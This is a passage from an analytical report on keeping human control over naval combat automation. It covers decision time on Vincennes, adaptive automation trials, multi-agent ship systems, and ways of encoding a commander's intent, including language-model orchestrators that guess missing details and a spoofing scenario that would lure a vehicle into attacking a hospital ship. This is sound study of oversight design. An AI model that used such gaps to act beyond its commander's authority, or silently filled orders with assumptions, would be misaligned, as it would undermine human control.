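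That was long enough for someone to read the altitude from a console, although approval can fail even when there is time to check. But the false reports of a descent began when the aircraft was about 15 miles away. By the same calculation, the captain had 18 to 28 seconds to judge those reports, which seemed to confirm the threat, compared with around three minutes to judge the aircraft itself.

Suppose a contact approaches at 20 miles a minute. *Vincennes*'s missile took 21 seconds to reach its target 8 miles away, and in that time this contact would travel 7 miles. To hit it 8 miles away, the ship would have to launch when the contact was 15 miles away. A faster contact therefore arrives sooner, and the last safe point for launching is farther from the ship.

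| Contact | Ship must launch by | Time until then | Left after 32 seconds of delays | Each, if one person judges six in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles a minute, from 29 miles | 10 miles | 228 s | 196 s | 33 s |
| 6 miles a minute, from 29 miles | 10 miles | 190 s | 158 s | 26 s |
| 6 miles a minute, new report at 15 miles | 10 miles | 50 s | 18 s | 3 s |
| 20 miles a minute, from 29 miles | 15 miles | 42 s | 10 s | Under 2 s |
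| 20 miles a minute, from 20 miles | 15 miles | 15 s | None | None |

If an officer took up to 30 seconds to decide, like Calfee and Rowe's cautious decision-maker, they could just about judge six contacts moving at an airliner's speed. The same officer would have to rush to judge a single fast contact and could not judge six. The console might still display an approval prompt and record that somebody pressed the button, but the officer would not have had time to judge the six contacts.

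Exercises can hide how much work a crew would face in combat. Iversen and DiVita (2019), in *Modeling of Cognitive Loading aboard Naval Surface Combatants*, reported that crews in US fleet exercises faced one or two realistic threats at a time, not salvos of five or six. They also described how a tactical action officer had to follow an unconnected set of sources: an Aegis terminal, an internal voice circuit, chat messages, web pages and radio. Navy planners had relied on experts' "guesstimates" of how long tasks took. Iversen and DiVita proposed simulating each team member's work, including the time spent talking, to find where it piles up and where automation would help most.

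Designers can recover some time by detecting contacts earlier, sharing them among more people or cutting delays. Halving the 32 seconds of delay would add only a tenth to the 158 seconds available for the airliner, but would raise the time for the fast contact from 10 seconds to 26. If the time available is still shorter than a trained person needs, designers should remove the approval step, and the commander's judgement has to be built into the limits instead.

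### Adaptive automation and working agreements

The time available to the crew changes as contacts appear and disappear, so a division of work that suits a quiet period may fail when more contacts appear. Under adaptive automation, software takes over some tasks when people have too much to do. It returns them when the workload falls, because people with too little to do also lose attention and awareness.

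Researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, designed a scheme for naval combat systems. The operator and the software each assess every track continuously, and the system stores their conclusions separately. De Greef and Arciszewski describe four settings, which can differ by task and by track. At ADVICE, the operator can look up the software's assessment with a key press. At CONSENT, despite the name, the operator still does the work, but the software also sends an alert when the two assessments differ. At VETO, the software acts and informs the operator, who can intervene. At SYSTEM, the software takes over the task entirely. Comparing assessments in this way might have helped on *Vincennes*, where the crew spoke of an F-14 while the main record held only a civil transponder code.

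The system helps operators in two ways. Local aiding deals with one neglected track, such as a contact still unidentified at the identification safety range. Global aiding transfers some of an overloaded operator's tracks, starting with the work the operator can give up with the least harm to their understanding of the situation.

Deciding when to transfer work is difficult. An overloaded operator may be too busy to ask for help. Heart rate and similar signals lag behind events, and they can show strain in someone who is performing well. Using particular tactical events as triggers is simple, but de Greef and Arciszewski pointed out in an earlier paper that it ignores how much capacity the operator has left. The Dutch researchers therefore combined several measures: the number of tracks, how many were unknown, suspect or hostile, how often the operator's assessment differed from the software's,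 and how quickly the operator responded to alerts.

The commander also needs to know that software will not take over a decision reserved for people. For this purpose, Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, proposed working agreements in which users set the lowest and highest levels of automation before an operation. An agreement might let the software identify apparent airliners at VETO during busy periods, but never let it go above ADVICE when choosing whom to engage.

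In one of two experiments reported by De Greef and Arciszewski, 18 university students worked at a simplified naval console. They had to classify and identify every track within 38 nautical miles and engage any that dived toward the ship. The three scenarios contained 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. Every 100 seconds the students rated their workload from one to five, and the ratings rose significantly from each scenario to the next. This supports counting tracks as a measure of workload, but the number of tracks and their difficulty increased together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

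The other experiment used four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. After a day of instruction and practice, they built up the tactical picture, defended a simulated ship, steered it and directed its helicopter in four scenarios of about 20 minutes each. Two scenarios involved conventional air and surface warfare, and the other two involved smuggling and a possible terrorist attack. The participants performed clearly better with adaptive automation, but their ratings of workload and trust did not differ. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports an efficiency gain of 60% overall and 65% in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios, with no negative side effects.

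The runs without adaptive help showed a problem with asking people how busy they are. The smuggling scenarios contained more ambiguous tracks than the conventional ones, and participants responded more slowly and left more tracks waiting, yet they rated their workload no higher. They seem to have kept the effort comfortable by watching a smaller area around the ship. One participant said afterwards that "his workload should have been five for much of the time" because he had not finished the work.

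Performance measures can mislead as well. In the smuggling scenarios, the warfare officers left more alerts unanswered than their assistants did, probably because they were trained to concentrate on the dangerous cases. Software could wrongly classify this sensible choice as overload. Counting how often an operator disagrees with the software has a more serious weakness, because the software may be wrong. On a ship with *Gettysburg*'s IFF fault, an operator who correctly recognised friendly jets might disagree with the software more and more often, and the system could respond by giving the software more of the work.

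### Several agents and one command team

The Dutch experiments gave each operator one software partner. A warship has many systems that compete for the same radar, helicopter and electrical power, and for control of the ship's course. Two projects have tried to coordinate these systems through software agents, programs that each plan within one area.

In *IMMENS*, Barnhoorn, Rakhorst-Oudendijk and colleagues describe a TNO concept in which agents called managers sit above the ship's existing systems. Each resource belongs to one manager, and the others must request it. The command team states its aim, and an agent called the director scores the current situation against that aim. The director then asks the managers for capabilities that might improve the situation. If crew members are injured, for example, the personnel safety score falls and the director may ask for a medical evacuation.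 The managers return partial plans, and the director evaluates them together because a helicopter assigned to one task is not available for another. The director ends any deadlock between managers by choosing which plan to propose, but the command team decides whether to carry it out.

The TNO team built a demonstrator around a scenario in which a frigate escorts a vessel, such as an oil tanker, through a narrow strait. A drone attack wounds three of the frigate's crew, and an evacuation helicopter is on its way when two fighters appear six minutes from the ship. Three Dutch navy experts explained how they would handle the scenario today, watched a walkthrough of the demonstrator and then scored its claimed benefits by consensus. Human-factors specialists reviewed the demonstrator separately.

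The experts liked having the whole plan on a screen, because at present only the commander knows all of it. They also valued "plays", which are prepared plans that the crew can select and adjust. They had trouble with the scores, and one expert asked how to compare a large fall in anti-submarine performance with a small gain in the safety of personnel. They also could not tell whether a plan kept within the constraints the crew had set. These gaps are serious because the system depends on the crew's decision, and an officer who cannot compare two plans can only accept the director's choice or reject it on instinct. The experts also warned that an order given aloud to a shipmate would never reach the software, so the crew and IMMENS could soon be following different plans.

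Britain's Intelligent Ship project let real operators work with a larger set of agents. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK Ministry of Defence, ran it in three phases. In *The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, Tate, Purvis and colleagues describe a network that passed requests and data between agents for navigation, engineering, damage control, planning and air defence. The network could hold an agent's output until a person approved it. The air-defence agent recommended courses of action, which an operator could accept or veto, depending on the mode.

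An agent called CIAO weighed conflicting proposals and recommended one to the crew. For example, a course that avoids a collision may block a weapon's line of sight, and the engines may lack the power for a course that satisfies both needs. Cooke and Tate (2023), in *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*, acknowledge that most areas outside navigation had only one agent, so the trials produced few conflicts for CIAO to resolve.

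In the final trial, military advisers played the commanding officer, two warfare officers, the officer of the watch and the marine engineer. They completed five runs, covering planning, transit, air defence and damage control. In some runs each agent worked as a separate aid and the operators carried information between them, while in others the agents exchanged information directly. After each run the operators answered questionnaires on workload, situational awareness and trust.

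With the agents connected, the operators felt less hurried and perhaps under less mental strain, especially in air defence and damage control. But they were less aware of the situation during planning and transit, and they trusted the system less. Cooke and Tate call the results only indicative. There were few operators, they had little training, and the agents varied widely in quality. The connected runs also came first, so the operators knew the events better by the time they used the separate aids. That practice could explain their greater awareness in the later runs. It should also have made those runs feel easier, yet the operators felt more hurried in them, so the finding about time pressure looks somewhat firmer than the finding about awareness.

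In the early trials, the operators were also wary because the software gave them little confirmation that it was doing its work, so they kept checking by voice. The developers built a status display, but the servers could not run it alongside the agents in the final trial. Tate and Cooke report in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* that awareness and trust also suffered when operators could not tell whether an agent had no answer or was still calculating. An agent that settles conflicts could make this worse if it shows the crew only the winning plan, because disagreement between agents is a sign that the situation is uncertain.

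For the third phase, Dstl focused on air defence and designed the team's roles around the work rather than existing Royal Navy ranks. Tate and Cooke sorted decisions by time, risk and complexity, and looked for "hot spots" where speed or complexity would put the most pressure on people and machines. They also compared ways of settling conflicts, including fixed rules, which people can inspect, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. They envisaged several agents settling conflicts under a senior agent. Experiments had not yet used realistic data, which would have the gaps and noise of a working ship's sensors.

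### Fixed or changing divisions

With a fixed division of work, the crew can practise the same jobs until each person knows what the others and the software will do. If the division changes during an engagement, two people may each believe that the software is handling a track, or the software may act on a track that an officer is still considering. Van Tuijn and colleagues list this "mode confusion" among the disadvantages of their own design. Tate and Cooke draw a parallel with driver-assistance systems in cars and call for a clear policy on when levels of automation change and who is responsible after each change.

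Frizell and Weir (2024) explain in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* why sudden handovers from automation to a person are dangerous at sea. A self-driving car can warn its driver that it is about to leave the motorway, or pull over if the driver isn't ready. A warship's automation is more likely to reach its limits during an attack or after battle damage. The person who takes over may have little idea what has been happening, may be out of practice, and may do the task only as a secondary duty. They advise designers to avoid such handovers if possible, along with jobs in which a person only monitors automation that has control. They warn that designers can accidentally create a monitoring job by automating two posts and leaving one operator to watch both.

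Their argument counts against some fixed divisions, since a permanent "action unless vetoed" arrangement also makes somebody a monitor. A fixed division must also suit both quiet periods and the busiest moments. If designers plan for the busiest moments, the crew has little to do for most of a deployment and loses the skills it would need if the software failed. If they plan for an ordinary day, the crew will be overloaded in an attack. Adaptive automation avoids that choice. Tate and Cooke suggest that operators might take manual control in peacetime to stay in practice and learn the software's limits.

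The Dutch trial found a large gain and is the best evidence here for letting the division of work change. But a trial of eight people in 20-minute scenarios would be unlikely to reveal a rare and dangerous confusion about who was in control. The results support shifting routine work, such as identifying apparent airliners, between crew and software more than they support shifting the authority to fire. That authority can stay fixed while the software handles more or fewer of the routine tracks within a working agreement.

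The direction of a transfer also matters. Frizell and Weir worry about work returning to a person in a crisis, whereas the Dutch system moves work to the software in a crisis and returns it when things are quiet. The two positions conflict mainly if the software fails while it holds the extra work, because the crew would then get all of it back during the crisis. A working agreement should therefore limit the software's share to what the crew could take back without warning.

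## Putting a commander's intent into a form a machine can follow

Approval steps and working agreements limit what software may do, but they do not describe what the commander wants to achieve. An order such as "protect the convoy without escalating" is clear enough to an experienced officer. Before a program can follow it, somebody has to turn it into goals, limits and conditions that the program can check against its data.

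### One order written as rules

Suppose a commander aboard a frigate leads a patrol that also includes two uncrewed boats with cameras, radios and loudspeakers. Four merchant ships will leave at 06:00 and sail 120 miles along a disputed coast at 10 knots. The commander's staff might write the patrol's order as follows, with distances in nautical miles.

| Part of the order | What the staff write |
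|---|---|
| Goal | All four merchant ships finish the route undamaged |
| Prohibitions | No firing without the commander's approval, except at a missile close to the ships; no blocking another vessel's path |
| Area | The uncrewed boats stay within 5 miles of the convoy's average position and at least 12 miles from the coast |
| Time limits | A boat follows any one vessel for at most 20 minutes, and allows two minutes for a reply to each warning |
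| Priorities | If an unknown or foreign government vessel approaches, steer the convoy away; if that fails, warn the vessel; if that fails, put a boat between it and the convoy |
| Ask the commander | When a vessel ignores two warnings, when sources disagree about its identity, or when two rules conflict |
| Expiry | All permissions end at 18:00, and the boats return to the frigate |

"Without escalating" is the hardest part of the order to write down, because no sensor measures escalation. The staff have replaced it with things the patrol can detect, such as how many warnings a vessel has ignored. They have also ranked the patrol's responses, because protecting the convoy can conflict with avoiding escalation. Driving off a suspicious vessel may be the surest way to protect the convoy, but it could start the confrontation the commander wants to avoid.

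Limits on area and time have a long history in weapons that choose their own targets. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes a small US loitering weapon that could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared that it would attack the wrong things, especially in larger areas or on longer missions. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, also calls for something like an expiry, since a weapon must complete an engagement within the time its commander and operators intended, or else stop or seek further human input.

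### Three events the rules do not cover

At 09:00 a fishing boat catches fire 11 miles from the coast, and its crew jump into the sea. One of the uncrewed boats is two miles away, but its rules keep it at least 12 miles from the coast, so it stays on patrol. It doesn't ask the commander either, because none of the conditions for asking applies: the fishing boat has approached nobody, and the sources don't conflict on what it is. The law of the sea requires ships to help people in danger, and the commander would at least want to decide whether to send the boat in. The staff left rescue out of the rules because a sailor would not have needed a written instruction about it.

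At 11:00 one merchant ship loses engine power and stops, while the other three sail on. By 13:00 they are 20 miles ahead. The average position of the four ships is (0 + 20 + 20 + 20) ÷ 4 = 15 miles ahead of the stopped ship. The uncrewed boats must stay within 5 miles of that point, so they can get no closer than 10 miles to the stopped ship, which most needs an escort.

At 14:00 the two governments agree that the coastal state's coastguard will escort the convoy for the rest of the route. Nobody updates the patrol's software. When a coastguard ship approaches, the patrol steers the convoy away and the boats warn the ship twice. The rules then require the patrol to consult the commander, but it has already tried to drive off an invited escort.

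It would be easy to add a rule for each event afterwards. A general rule, such as "ask the commander if anything unusual happens", is harder to write because the software would have to recognise what is unusual. The patrol saw a neutral fishing boat, four merchant ships and an approaching government vessel, none of which was unusual by the categories in the table.

### Pre-set engagement rules

Aegis crews already turn part of a commander's intent into software settings called doctrine. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military standard for technical manuals, refers to a function that lets crews enter doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions to threats.

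On Aegis ships such as Australia's Hobart-class destroyers, the crew enter the conditions and reactions as rules before a mission. The captain decides when to activate the rules, and the system then applies them to each track while someone supervises. According to Work, Aegis can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

The commander also chooses how much to automate. FAS's *WEAPON POSTURE 1*, a US Navy training slide, leaves automatic tracking and engagement to "command discretion". In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, said that the system could in theory operate fully autonomously, but that how far it does depends on how much the crew trusts it. He also described a mission planner that crews use to divide the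 radar's effort between ballistic missiles and other air threats, according to the ship's position, mission and priorities. The system monitors its performance against that plan. Newer software gives the operator probabilities or reasons for its choices, though Calabrese added that engagements often leave no time for an operator to be in the loop.

Crews can write rules using only the conditions that the designers have provided. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. If the software had no way to mark friendly jets' return path to a carrier, a crew could not write a rule to protect that path.

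Rules of this kind work best against a narrow class of targets in a place with few bystanders. Work's clearest example is CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. It ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. There were no civilian vessels at that depth, and friendly submarines would have known where the mines were. The convoy's route has ferries, fishing boats and coastguard ships, so this method suits only the convoy order's exception for a missile close to the ships. The rest of the order concerns vessels that may turn out to be harmless, and a rule that links a type of track to a reaction doesn't include the patrol's purpose.

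### Formal mission orders

Uncrewed vehicles on long missions need instructions that cover more than threats. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes how the Naval Postgraduate School in California and the company Raytheon wrote whole missions in a form that both officers and vehicles can read. They call their method the Mission Execution Ontology. An ontology here is a formal list of concepts, such as mission, goal, constraint and vehicle, and of the relations between them.

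Analysts begin by dividing the order into phases, each with its own goal. A phase ends in success, failure or exception, and each result leads to a different next phase. The convoy patrol's warning phase would succeed if the vessel turned away, and the boat would go back to watching. The phase would fail if the vessel ignored two warnings, and the boat would then ask the commander. If the boat could not warn the vessel without going within 12 miles of the coast, that would be an exception, and the boat would hold its position and report.

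Before settling on this simple logic, the School tried one closer to human reasoning in its underwater vehicle Phoenix, which first went to sea in the mid-1990s. The researchers realised that they could not, in general, prove such missions correct. For Phoenix's successor, Aries, they limited each mission to a finite set of states and checked every possible outcome. They later added "exception" so that a mission could respond when a goal would break an ethical constraint.

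A mission with eight phases, three possible results for each and no repeated phases has at most 3⁸ = 6,561 routes through it, few enough for a computer to check them all. Work at sea often involves repeating a task, so the analysts also have to state when to stop, for example after a maximum number of attempts, at a deadline or when fuel runs low.

The analysts then write the phases in Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured vocabulary close to naval terminology. They convert these descriptions into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and use standard software to look for contradictions and missing prerequisites. Suppose the convoy order required a boat to warn vessels by radio and also to keep radio silence. The software could find the conflict before the boat sailed, if someone had recorded that a radio warning is a transmission. It could also find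 that a boat assigned to give warnings by loudspeaker had no loudspeaker.

The analysts then run the mission in a simulator, revise it and repeat. Before issuing the order, an officer reviews it and should be able to say, "I understand and approve this human-robot mission". If the officer cannot follow the order well enough to say so, Brutzman and colleagues conclude that it probably needs clarifying.

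Two of the four test missions resemble the convoy patrol. In one, an uncrewed vehicle overtakes pirates who are chasing a merchant ship. It searches, approaches, warns and, if necessary, attacks, while the human commander controls the pace, confirms the identification and must order any lethal force. In the other, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to be emitting a warship's radar signals. A vehicle that reacts directly to the signals attacks the hospital ship, which would be a war crime. A vehicle following the formal order compares the signals with other information and needs a person's permission to fire, so it reports the threat and starts looking for whoever is responsible.

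These results come from designed scenarios and simulation, and Brutzman and colleagues recommended field experiments as a next step. Their vocabulary also had gaps. To make a vehicle scan for ships, they had to use a goal called "SampleEnvironment", which they found awkward. More basically, a logical check shows whether an order is consistent, not whether it is what the commander wants. "Stay within 5 miles of the convoy's average position" contradicts nothing else in the convoy order, so it would pass the check. A simulation would reveal the problem only if it included a merchant ship stopping.

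### RECITAL

Many orders must also pass between several ships and headquarters. McDermott and Folds (2022), in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, propose a language for this called RECITAL, for "Rules of Engagement, Commander's Intent, and Transfer of Authority Language". They argue that organisations almost always communicate rules, intent and authority separately, and that this is a common cause of failures of control. They find the same three elements in a Tesla. A driver who turns off the requirement to confirm each lane change transfers authority to the car. The driver's choice of settings expresses intent, and the manual contains the rules.

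The designer starts with the commander's intent. McDermott and Folds, following earlier work by Gustavsson and colleagues, divide it into a purpose, key actions, a desired end state and "expressives", which are statements that convey further intent. "Without escalating" would be an expressive. The designer then adds the rules of engagement and records which person or machine has authority for each action. Next, the designer draws the chain of command as a hierarchy of human and automated controllers and works out what information each one needs.

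Everyone draws on the same information but can choose how much of it to see. McDermott and Folds define six levels of detail. The top level has one picture and two or three sentences, which readers can absorb in 10 seconds or less. For the convoy, it might give the goal, the expected arrival time and the number of vessels nearby. The second level takes up to 30 seconds and adds the main reasons the plan should work. The third describes the sequence of actions, usually in under five minutes. The last three levels are a fuller briefing, the complete plan and detailed logs, for people who need them.

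The main example is a search for sea mines. An uncrewed aircraft working with the USS *Coronado* fails, and the crew have to borrow an experimental one from the USS *San Diego*. The replacement can search for mines and neutralise them automatically, but *Coronado*'s operators do not know it well. They have to take control of it, check which rules now apply, revise the plan and later hand the aircraft back at an agreed point. RECITAL would give them the commander's intent, the rules and the limits of their authority together, along with a narrated story for rehearsing the mission.

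This would help after the convoy splits. If a second frigate came to guard the stopped merchant ship and took over one of the uncrewed boats, the frigate's captain would receive the patrol's purpose along with control of the boat. But someone would first have to notice that the convoy had split. RECITAL is also still a concept with a prototype interface. Recording "without escalating" under expressives keeps the phrase for people to read, but does not give a program a way to act on it.

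### Language models that translate spoken orders

McDermott and Folds (2022) considered it impractical to give software orders in free text because this required far better language processing than was then available. Language models have since made it practical enough for the Pentagon to invest in. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) opened a competition, with $100 million in prizes, to build an "orchestrator": software that would turn a commander's speech, text or touch into tasks for uncrewed vehicles. Commanders should be able to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language (DIU, 2026). According to Breaking Defense (2026), each drone currently needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks. The orchestrator is supposed to let one person without special training direct a whole group.

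A system of this kind would first convert speech to text. A language model would then pick out the effects, constraints, timing and priorities, and write tasks in a format that the vehicles accept. Other software could check the tasks and divide them among the vehicles, which would report back as they worked. Parts of this already exist. Strachan's *Team Players* describes two university systems, Word2Wave and OceanChat, that turn spoken or written instructions into structured missions for underwater vehicles. It also describes a commercial product, Anura, that lets users direct uncrewed systems by voice.

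Strachan warns that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, and that a small difference in wording can change the task. Suppose a convoy's commander says, "Keep that trawler away from the ships." The model has to decide whether the boats should warn the trawler or block its path, and how far "away" is. If it picks three miles, that number will look the same in the finished task as one the commander chose. A more capable model may guess better, but it will still be guessing, because the commander didn't give a distance. Strachan adds that language models have no inherent understanding of international law, rules of engagement or thresholds for escalation. Any authority they receive should therefore be explicit, limited and reversible, and they should never infer it.

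A language model's ability to fill gaps in an order could also be useful. The model has learned from a great deal of text about ships and emergencies, so it might recognise that a burning fishing boat needs help even though the convoy order never mentions rescue. The other methods could do this only if someone had planned for it. But the commander cannot know in advance which gaps the model will fill well.

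Brutzman and colleagues rejected general AI methods for the highest level of mission control because they considered such methods too unpredictable for a person to take responsibility for the result. One way to meet their objection is to have a language model draft the formal mission order, a logic checker test it, and an officer approve it. The checker would find contradictions but accept a wrong guess that was consistent with everything else, so the officer would still need to see which details the model had added.

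The next table applies each method to the three events. The entries are reasoned expectations, since nobody has tested the methods on this case.

| Method | Burning fishing boat | Split convoy | Coastguard escort | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-set engagement rules | No reaction, because the boat is not a threat | The crew must notice and respond | The crew must change the settings | Decades of service in air defence |
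| Formal mission orders | Ignored, unless analysts wrote a rescue phase | Passes the logic check; a simulation might reveal it | Needs a new order | Scenarios and simulation |
| RECITAL | A person who notices can consult the purpose | Records who takes charge of each group | One update can cover intent, rules and authority | Concept and prototype interface |
| Language models | May infer a rescue, or may not | May notice, or may keep using the average | The commander can correct the order in a sentence | University and commercial systems for simpler tasks |

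### Synthesized Command and Control

All four methods can end with a person approving an action. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that this approval comes too late. By the time a person decides whether to approve a strike, an AI system may already have narrowed the choices by positioning forces and ranking targets. Requiring approval for every earlier step would give up the speed that made the system attractive. They conclude that designers should build the commander's preferences into the software from the start.

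The coastguard ship illustrates their point. By the time the question reaches the commander, the patrol has already turned the convoy away and issued two warnings, and refusing to go further cannot undo those steps. But refusing final approval can still prevent a shot, and the captain of *Gettysburg* could have prevented two shots this way.

Annett and Giordano call their alternative Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. They borrow an idea from signal processing, in which a filter strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, like the bass and treble controls on a stereo. In their model, the behaviour of an AI agent is a spectrum, A(f). The low frequencies are things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, policy and long-term goals. The high frequencies are quick responses to local events. A weighting function, W(f), sets how strongly each part of the spectrum affects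 what the agent does, depending on the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions. Applying it to A(f) gives the governed behaviour, S(f). In its simplest form this would be:

*S(f) = W(f) × A(f)*

Suppose one of the convoy's uncrewed boats has a slow behaviour, keeping its station, with a strength of 10, and a fast one, chasing a vessel that turns suddenly, with a strength of 8. On a tense but peaceful day, the commander's staff might weight the slow behaviour at 1 and the fast one at 0.25. The governed strengths would then be 10 and 2, so the boat would mostly keep its station. If an attack began, the staff could raise the fast behaviour's weight to 1. These numbers are invented, since Annett and Giordano give none, but they show how a commander might make a machine more restrained without listing every situation.

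The convoy example shows a weakness in the model. Firing a shot, sending a radio warning and turning to rescue someone are all fast responses, so a low weight on high frequencies would weaken all three, although the commander wants to discourage only the shot. A small weight also doesn't prohibit firing. If the software reduces the tendency to fire by 90%, 10% of it remains. Annett and Giordano also mention "structured constraints", which could forbid some actions outright, but they do not explain how these would combine with the weights. They say they are extending the model with fuzzy logic, which represents degrees of control between fully human and fully automatic.

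The definition of S(f) is also unsettled. The text of the Breaking Defense article defines it as the system's realised behaviour, meaning its decisions and actions after weighting, but the diagram caption calls it "supervisory constraints", which people would put in. The difference affects how anyone could test the model, because an observer could measure realised behaviour by watching the boats, while a designer could read constraints from a settings file. The article reports no test, so SYNTHComm is for now an argument about where to put human control, with a sketch of the mathematics.

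An earlier version, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), kept more of the human's role during an operation. It included compulsory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation, outputs people can understand, and decision logs they can audit. Annett and Giordano also warned that AI was removing friction that had once forced people to pause and reflect. The later article puts more weight on control through design and configuration. The earlier version is more useful for the convoy because it would let the staff shape the boats' behaviour from 06:00 and still require a question before any step that could escalate.

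### When early intent is wrong or out of date

The main objection to building in a commander's intent early is that it may be wrong from the start or become wrong later. The convoy order was reasonable at 06:00 but wrong at 14:00, four hours before it expired. SYNTHComm's weights are supposed to change with context, but they can respond only to changes the software can detect, and radar data would not show that two governments had reached an agreement.

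Real orders have caused this kind of trouble. *Vincennes* had a standing instruction to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy. This was a form of early intent, and it applied to an airliner as readily as to a fighter. In *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper, Montgomery (2019) describes the opposite mistake in a fictional attack on the destroyer USS *Nitze* near a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea. The crew have set Aegis to require an operator's permission before firing because they are on a peacetime mission. When the alarm sounds, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away, and they hit the ship before its defences can work. Montgomery uses the story to argue that policy-makers assume crews have more time than they do. The story cannot show how often that happens, but it shows how a setting chosen for restraint can remain in force after conditions have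 changed.

Sometimes a commander must decide early. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes "advance control directives", a kind of contract in which people authorise a machine's future actions. These directives are meant for operations that are very slow or too fast for anyone to intervene. The missile exception in the convoy order is a simple example, because the commander has to settle it before any missile appears.

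For slower decisions, the staff can reduce the risk by setting a shorter expiry, so that the commander has to renew the order every three hours instead of once a day. This also helps when a boat has lost contact and cannot receive a correction. However, each renewal takes some of the commander's attention, and a commander who renews the same order for the fifth time may do so without thinking. The staff can also list the assumptions behind the order, such as "the coastguard is not cooperating", and name someone to watch for news that would overturn them.

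### Confirming the order before the machine acts

A commander can catch some mistakes before the mission starts if the software shows how it has interpreted the order. One technique is for the software to restate the order as the tasks it will carry out, marking every detail that the commander did not supply. For "stay close to the convoy", the display might read, "Remain within 5 miles (assumed) of the average position of the four merchant ships (assumed)." The word "average" could prompt the commander to ask what happens if one ship falls behind.

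The six levels of detail from McDermott and Folds could make restatements practical. Before the convoy sails, people have time to read the whole plan. If the commander changes the order during the mission, they may be able to take in only a ten-second summary of what has changed.

Sample cases can reveal problems that are hard to see in a restatement of the order. The software shows on a map what the boats would do under the finished order in a set of situations. The staff should include cases just inside and just outside each limit, cases where two rules apply, and cases where none does. If one vessel were stopped 13 miles from the coast and another at 11, the commander would see that a boat could approach the first but not the second. Someone might then ask what the boat should do if people aboard the second vessel were in danger.

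The software can also flag conflicts, such as one in the convoy order. After a vessel has ignored two warnings, the order's priorities require the patrol to put a boat between that vessel and the convoy, but the boat may then block the vessel's path, which the prohibitions forbid. The order also requires the patrol to ask the commander at that point, but doesn't specify whether the boat should move before the commander answers. A checker like the one Brutzman and colleagues describe could find such conflicts if the staff had defined "between" and "blocking" precisely enough. The commander would then have to resolve them, perhaps by deleting the instruction to move in between.

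A vehicle must also be able to confirm that an order is complete and comes from its commander. Brutzman and colleagues recommend digital signatures, which show who issued an order and whether anyone has altered it, and a shared ledger of messages, in which a gap shows that one is missing. They point out that a single lost message can invalidate everything a vehicle does afterwards. On the convoy patrol, the lost message might announce that the coastguard is now a friend. No staff officer would have included that case among the samples at 06:00, so the commander also needs a quick way to change the order and a display showing which boats have received the change.

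## Designing what the crew sees and controls

A commander who has checked an order in advance still depends on screens to see whether it still suits the situation. A screen can show the deciding fact but make it hard to find. On *Vincennes*, the airliner's true altitude was a number in a small text display, and the captain's air-warfare adviser did not look at it.

### What a decision display must show

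Each row of the table starts from a question an officer may have about a contact or about the ship's own equipment.

| Question | What the display should show | Case |
|---|---|---|
| What has the contact been doing? | Its height, speed and course over the past few minutes, with the trend in a word or arrow | The false reports of a descent on *Vincennes* |
| Why does it have this label? | Evidence for and against, what is still unknown, and who or what set the label | The standing instruction that made an airliner an assumed enemy |
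| How old is this reading, and where did it come from? | The time since each reading and the sensor or ship that supplied it | The military code from a separate IFF unit on *Vincennes* |
| Are the sensors working? | Known faults, and signs of faults nobody has reported | The IFF failure on *Gettysburg* |
| Who or what is in control? | The current mode, and the station or program in control | The steering of USS *John S. McCain* |
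| What will the system do next? | The next action and the time until it happens | The countdown in van Tuijn and colleagues' design for uncrewed boats |
| How do I stop it? | One control, always in the same place, with confirmation that it worked | An override button that nobody pressed on *John S. McCain* |

The age of a reading matters because an aircraft flying at 6 nautical miles a minute covers 3 miles in 30 seconds. A reply received 30 seconds ago from 25 miles away may have come from a contact that is now at 22 miles, or from a different aircraft.

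Sensor faults are the hardest to display, because equipment that has failed without an alarm can look the same as working equipment that is detecting nothing. Software could check the sensor's readings against something the crew already knows. If five friendly jets are in the air and only three answer an IFF challenge, the display could warn that a missing reply may be due to a fault in the ship's own equipment.

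Showing all seven answers on the screen for every contact would make the important ones hard to find. Designers have to choose which answers stay visible and which appear only when an officer calls them up.

### The TADMUS display

After the *Vincennes* shootdown, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe the programme's prototype display in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. They designed it for the captain and the tactical action officer (TAO) of a single ship defending itself against aircraft near a coast.

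The programme first analysed how these officers think. When they assessed a situation, 87% of their information exchanges involved matching events to something they had seen before. In another 12%, they put together a new explanation for what they saw. They chose 94% of their responses by recognising a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement. In tests with existing equipment, their memory slips included recalling track 7003 as 7033 and a climbing aircraft as descending.

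The designers wanted to support these habits and leave the decisions to the officers. The prototype uses data the ship already has and turns numbers into pictures where it can. It fills two touchscreens, in fixed areas so that no window can cover another. A map shows where the contacts are, and several other areas deal with particular problems:

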